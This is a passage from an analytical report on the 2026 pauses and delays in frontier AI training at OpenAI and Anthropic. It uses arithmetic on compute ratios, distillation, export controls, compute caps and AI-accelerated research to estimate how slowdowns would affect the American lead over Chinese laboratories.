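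Any effect on the gap with China would have been too small to detect. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the best score on Epoch's index rose by about ten points a year. At that pace, it rises 0.3 points in 11 days and about 1.2 in six weeks, and Epoch treats scores within one point as equal. Schmidt's forecast that a six-month pause would benefit China therefore remains untested. The effect of a long American slowdown on Chinese progress would have to be estimated with models.

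### The competitive cost

On 30 November OpenAI said that it had paused its most capable models in September despite the competitive disadvantage, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* and Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Neither article quantifies the disadvantage. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* explains that later launches would reduce revenue, but doesn't estimate the loss. The claim is believable, but OpenAI made it while arguing for common rules that would spare cautious companies such a disadvantage.

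The available numbers measure other things. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the July hack. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. With a fixed number of chips, that overhead would reduce the work OpenAI can do on those models by about a sixth (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). Over a year, that equals about two months of lost work, compared with two weeks for the August pause. Two months is too high for the company as a whole, because the overhead varies a lot between workloads and doesn't apply to all of training. Even so, the permanent safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause during which it introduced them.

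Lost sales are even less certain. On 11 September OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was using up its capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. If OpenAI could switch idle training chips to serving the customers it was turning away, a short pause might even have raised its revenue for a few days. A longer pause would eventually leave it selling an older model than its competitors sold.

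### Anthropic postpones its next model

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that the company would extend the delay if security and alignment were not good enough by then, and that no incident had prompted the decision. According to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the main purpose was to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

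Landymore and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* both describe this as a delay to the model's release. Pretraining happens months before release, so customers may not notice any difference until well into 2027. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept selling better models. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, it had announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month pretraining should have begun. In early November, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates as Critical for hacking.

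Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and it delayed full internal use of another, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It also plans to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next one.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, which would make a six-week delay equal to between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead. If the lead is four months, the shortest of the recent estimates, the delay equals about a third of it. But the delay affects only one American company, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei conceded that continuing smaller-scale research would recover some,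 but by no means all, of the lost time.

Anthropic also moved staff from developing models to safety and security. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. It says it has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety in August. If the transferred employees stay in their new jobs, research on new abilities could remain slower after training restarts. However, the number of people moved is weak evidence of what they achieve.

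Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic had floated on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reports that its shares rose 8% to $99 as news of the delay came out. This is weak evidence against the idea that a company's share price falls whenever it slows down, because it covers one day's trading in a newly listed company and other news may have moved the price. Anthropic was also near the top of the indexes and had new products to sell, and shareholders might react differently to a delay at a struggling company.

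### Endorsements and the fear of collusion

Leaders of rival AI laboratories praised each other's calls for restraint more readily than they coordinated a slowdown. According to Siddiqui, Bloomberg reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary slowdown with other laboratories, though agreement might be hard to reach. The next day Amodei published the first part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman agreed with it almost at once and Musk expressed support, but none of this committed anyone to stop on a particular date.

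OpenAI replied to Amodei's November announcement within hours. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and that developers prove their safeguards work before each increase. They suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The proposal specifies no consequences for a company that breaks the limits. Amodei wants a law that lets regulators block training or release.

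A law would avoid a problem that Altman had raised in July. He said the hard part was slowing down without the leading laboratories appearing to collude or using regulation to shut out competitors. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, whatever their motives. Critics have focused more on the second risk. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", meaning that it frightened people into adopting rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas this debate is public.

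Commercial interests make the companies' motives hard to judge. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Dean Ball, who leads strategic foresight at OpenAI, said that such open-weight models could undermine the leading laboratories' business. A general slowdown that restrained these models would protect that business and might also improve safety.

Even rivals willing to match a pause would need to know when it started and ended. OpenAI disclosed its September pause five days after it began, and announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. A competitor that had promised to stay paused for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on its announcements, would have resumed training three weeks after OpenAI.

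## Calculations of what a slowdown or a tighter control would do

The pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, and nobody can rerun the past four years without export controls, so analysts have to use calculations to estimate the effects of a long slowdown or much stricter controls. Most start with the puzzle of why American laboratories, which have many times more compute than Chinese ones, have led them by an average of only about seven months on Epoch AI's index.

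### Sixteen times the compute

ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress that could explain the size of the measured American lead. The Institute estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The Institute also estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments in training small models on R1's outputs, that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, which is close to the measured one.

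The figures of 16, 13 and 6.5 are the Institute's, and the next steps are arithmetic. Sixteen is four doublings. If the lead grows with the logarithm of compute, each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months:

lead from compute = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute).

Halving American compute would reduce the ratio to 8 and the lead due to compute to 9.75 months. Subtracting 6.5 months for distillation leaves 3.25 months. The conversion is consistent with another account of the Institute's work, in which 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

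Subtracting a fixed 6.5 months is questionable, though, because a follower that is closer behind has less to copy. If distillation instead always recovers half of the lead, halving American compute leaves a lead of 4.9 months.

| American compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
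| 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 0 | 3.25 months |

ChinaTalk concludes that restricting what American laboratories can use would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. The arithmetic supports this for a single halving of their compute. A freeze would reduce the lead much more. If American compute stopped growing while Chinese compute doubled every year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall to 8 after one year and 4 after two, and on the less favourable assumption the lead would be gone.

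The weakest input is the estimate of how much compute distillation saves. Epoch AI looked at the same kind of DeepSeek experiment and found a several-fold saving in pretraining compute on a science test, but at least a hundredfold saving on a mathematics test. At 3.25 months per doubling, a threefold saving is worth about five months and a hundredfold saving nearly 22. Epoch's Anson Ho weakly guesses that the saving across a broad range of skills is several-fold, which fits the Institute's fourfold figure. But both estimates draw on DeepSeek's experiments, so they don't independently confirm each other.

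The estimates are also less consistent than they seem. ChinaTalk adds two months for unreleased American models, which brings the measured lead to about nine months. If distillation shortens the lead by 6.5 months, the lead without it would be 15.5 months, more than the 13 that the compute advantage is supposed to explain. ChinaTalk also thinks that drafting as a whole shortens the lead more than distillation alone, which makes the mismatch larger. Either compute adds more to the lead than the Institute thinks, or drafting reduces it by less than estimated.

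A lead in months can also mean either how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, a distinction scaling01 makes. The two are equal while both sides improve at the same steady speed. But if a follower seven months behind slows to half speed because it has fewer new models to copy, it will need 14 months to reach the leader's present level. The measured gaps are all of the first kind, but someone deciding whether America has enough of a lead to slow down needs the second.

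### Holding models back from release

Laboratories could instead keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before release. ChinaTalk points out that this would not slow the growth of capabilities, so it isn't really pacing, but American regulation seems to be heading in that direction.

ChinaTalk argues that an extra six months of testing might use up very little of a 6.5-month American lead, because Chinese laboratories would also go six months without new models to learn from. The true gap, between the best model inside an American laboratory and the best Chinese one, could stay the same or widen.

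How far it widens depends on how Chinese laboratories respond. The table shows three possibilities, calculated from the Institute's figures on the assumption that American laboratories currently release models as soon as they finish them.

| Chinese response to a six-month delay | Behind the best unreleased US model | Behind the best released US model |
|---|---|---|
| Progress does not depend on American releases | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |
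| Copying recovers half the distance to the best released model | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Chinese models stay 6.5 months behind whatever is released | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |

In the middle row, Chinese laboratories would be 13 months behind if they could not copy anything. The best released model is six months behind the best unreleased one, which leaves seven months of progress for them to copy. They recover half of that, so they end up 9.5 months behind.

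The true gap does not shrink in any row, but the gap that customers can see shrinks in the first two. A delay could therefore preserve America's technical lead and still cost American companies sales. The widening would also take time, because Chinese laboratories could keep learning from models already on the market. And a model waiting for release can be stolen, which would give the thief everything the delay was meant to withhold.

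The blog post mtslive's *America First* argues similarly for slowing American models without a treaty, assuming that followers slow down when the leader does. It acknowledges that this is speculation and proposes testing it by measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models. The three rows of the table are three guesses at that number.

### What followers could do without American models

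*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) gives reasons to favour the first row. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, says that laboratories distil mainly because it is cheaper and easier than paying human experts, and that China has plenty of experts who could write training data instead. Distilled data also helps mostly in the early stages of training. The big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and a laboratory has to do that training itself.

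The last point weakens the Institute's estimate less than it seems to. A good start can save a lot of the expensive training that follows. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, and Chinese companies can copy some of what American models learn this way. Training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from a stronger one raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that without distillation the gap could almost double, the same proportion as in the Institute's estimate.

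Beren argues that people overrate distillation. If it is worth only two months, a measured lead of seven months implies a lead of nine from compute, or 2.25 months per doubling. Halving American compute would then shorten the lead over Chinese models by 2.25 months rather than 3.25. But the lower value for distillation also means that holding models back would shorten the lead more, because Chinese laboratories would lose less by having nothing new to copy. So scepticism about distillation is a stronger objection to release delays than to limits on compute.

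Chinese laboratories may also choose to stop copying. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling anyone else's models. One Chinese outlet said he thought copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. DeepSeek's founder had made a similar argument in 2024, when he said that China would always be a follower unless it became more original. The Information reported that Zhang wanted to avoid angering the White House.

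Ho doubts that laboratories with little compute will out-invent those with a lot. Testing new methods takes compute, richer laboratories can pay for the best researchers, and some inventions save more at larger scale. Copying published methods is easier. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. But richer laboratories can copy these methods too, and a follower that learns a method on the day of release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it.

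Tighter chip controls could make distillation more attractive. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that a shortage of chips and good data had led some laboratories to distil from Claude rather than build their own systems. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that distillation uses American servers to produce the data, which frees the distilling laboratory's own chips for other work. It also says that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, others can distil from that developer. Cutting the number of exchanges with Claude by 90% could therefore reduce the benefit to China by much less than 90%.

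### What the leaders would lose

Blocking distillation also costs money. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic may give up about 5% to 7% of its revenue through its new safeguards. If a 7% loss of revenue meant 7% less compute, it would shorten the lead by about ten days, at 3.25 months of lead per doubling of compute. That is far less than the months that distillation may take off the lead. The same conversion suggests that OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring its models would shorten the lead by less than a month, even if it applied to everything the company did.

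Safety rules like those now under discussion may have an even smaller effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, while America has a tenfold advantage in compute. If the upper estimate is treated as a 2% loss of compute, it amounts to a delay of about three days.

These conversions leave out investors. A laboratory that slows down for a year might lose customers, then funding, and then the data centres that funding would have built, so it could eventually lose far more compute than the first fall in revenue would suggest. ChinaTalk expects American laboratories to suffer but doubts that all the lost sales would go to Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and they would need many more chips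 to serve a large share of the American companies' customers.

### Rhodium's two paths to 2030

The other way to make room for a slowdown is to hold China back further. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, modelled two American policies in December 2026. In the transactional policy, the US government lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. In the strict policy, it enforces the controls on rented and smuggled chips and withdraws the licences for H200 sales.

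The ratios below are of all compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies. They are not comparable with the Institute's ratio of 16 to 1, which covers only the leading laboratories.

| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 (the peak) | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

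Rhodium says strict enforcement would double the ratio in 2027, from 6 to 12. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented and smuggled chips supply nearly half of China's compute. Losing all of them would raise a ratio of 6 to about 11, which roughly supports Rhodium's figure.

At the Institute's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, raising the ratio from 6 to 12 adds 3.25 months to the lead. The transactional policy also raises the ratio, but only to 7, so the strict policy's gain over it in 2027 is about two and a half months. By 2030 that gain is between 2.4 months, if Chinese chip output grows fast under both policies, and 5.7 months, if it grows slowly under both. Rhodium does not make this conversion, which also ignores distillation, and distillation would offset some of the gain.

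Critics of export controls would object to comparing the two policies with the same Chinese chip output, because they argue that strict controls make that output grow. On Rhodium's figures, if a strict policy produced fast growth and a transactional one slow growth, both would end at 5 to 1 in 2030. The strict policy would give America a larger lead before then, but the extra lead would be gone by 2030. America would be worse off in 2030 under the strict policy only if it sped up Chinese production by more than the difference between Rhodium's two cases. That seems unlikely while the same policy denies Chinese factories tools and memory.

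Officials also may not enforce the controls strictly, and Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies. ChinaTalk calculates that the November 2026 rule on rented chips would, by itself, delay China's frontier compute by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028 for every additional ten percentage points of China's rented compute that it stops. The headline gain of six months therefore corresponds to stopping roughly half of China's rented compute. ChinaTalk's uncertainty about how much the rule will stop accounts for about half the spread in its results.

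In ChinaTalk's model, a month of delay means that Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute a month later than they otherwise would, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. ChinaTalk expects the effect on model capability to be smaller, because followers can still copy.

National totals also don't show which companies lose. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can fall back on other income and probably on their stockpiled chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu have to keep releasing new models to raise money, and a Morningstar analyst quoted in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* said stalling would threaten their existence. Several of the strongest Chinese open-weight models came from these smaller companies, so the controls could weaken China's best models by more than the fall in its total compute implies.

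### Caps on compute and the growth of methods

A government that wanted to slow AI everywhere, not only in China, might cap how much compute anyone could use. Developers could still improve their models by finding better methods, unless finding those methods also takes a lot of compute.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much computation it takes to develop new algorithms. He listed 36 pretraining advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the calculations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. He then counted how many of the advances would have been possible under various caps on computation.

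Even very tight caps would have allowed about half of the 36 advances Barnett studied, whether they limited total calculations to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 or hardware to the equivalent of eight H100 chips. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, on a machine with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the 36 advances needed almost no calculation to test because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that only very tight restrictions would dramatically slow advances like the 36, and that export controls are unlikely to slow them in rival countries, which already have enough chips.

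The study probably understates the compute that researchers need, because it counts only the experiments in the published papers, not earlier failures or later tests of whether a method still worked in a large model. Ho says that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more for experiments than for final training runs. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, so some of the advances that took more compute than the caps allowed might have been possible anyway.

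The list is also limited to pretraining. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while the share for later stages of training rose from 5% to 55%. Barnett's results may therefore not apply to the methods that now matter most. The computation needed for a typical advance also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and if this continues, the median advance in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. A cap that would have done little in 2020 might then slow progress in 2028, although even 1,000 chips is far fewer than a frontier laboratory uses.

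Barnett counts every advance equally, so half of the advances may not account for half of the progress. But if experiments that need little compute produce much of the progress, a cap on large training runs would build up an overhang of unused methods. Barnett cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, a threefold saving is worth about five months of progress. A laboratory that obeyed a 12-month cap could therefore make up about five of those months as soon as the cap ended, by using the methods found in the meantime.

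By the same arithmetic, the other seven months would come from larger training runs. At 3.25 months per doubling, the frontier advances as if compute grew about 13-fold a year. If better methods account for a factor of three, larger training runs must account for a little over four. Companies that kept building data centres during the cap could recover those months too, so the cap would cause very little delay. The seven months would be a real delay if the cap also stopped companies from adding chips.

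Neither the American pause in virus research nor OpenAI's short hold on its largest training run can test this, because neither left anyone with a year's supply of unused chips.

### If AI speeds up AI research

All these conversions treat a month of lead as worth the same in 2028 as in 2026. That value would change if models began to do much of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). Rhodium says that AI companies have used AI for years to write code and improve their chips' efficiency, and that models that build their successors without human help are not yet possible but may be close.

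Suppose, with invented numbers, that one laboratory is six months ahead of another, and that a model at a certain level doubles the speed of research. The leader reaches that level first and makes 12 months' worth of ordinary progress in the six months before the follower reaches it. The follower then speeds up too, so the leader is still six months ahead by the calendar, but its advantage in ability has doubled. If a later model doubled the speed again, the advantage would double again.

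The gap could grow even when measured in time, because a company with more chips can use more AI systems to do research. Ho thinks this could widen the gap between rich and poor laboratories even if the compute gap stays the same. He says the current gains from AI-assisted research are perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expects that to change within a few years.

If the leader sells access to the model that speeds up research, the follower can narrow the gap by using and distilling it, and may not have to wait six months. A leader that keeps the model to itself protects its advantage but gives up the revenue. Even if the follower copies the model, it still needs chips to run large numbers of AI researchers.

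Because progress compounds, a leader that pauses at the wrong moment loses much more ground. If the leader in the example stops for six months just as it reaches the faster level, and the follower carries on, the two draw level and the leader gives up an advantage worth 12 months of ordinary progress rather than six. People worried about safety would most want to stop at that same moment. ChinaTalk considers one form of pacing that would limit the use of AI to automate AI research. This would hold the leader at ordinary speed until the follower caught up, unless the follower accepted the same limit or lacked the chips to take advantage.

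The date of any such acceleration also determines which of Rhodium's figures matter. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, with SMIC still catching up. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in tighter controls, also expects transformative AI by 2028. On that timetable, the 2027 ratio of 12 to 1 would matter most, and new Chinese factories would come too late. If the acceleration comes in the 2030s or is gradual, China would have time to build those factories, and the lead would depend much more on whether the 2030 ratio is 17 to 1 or 5 to 1.
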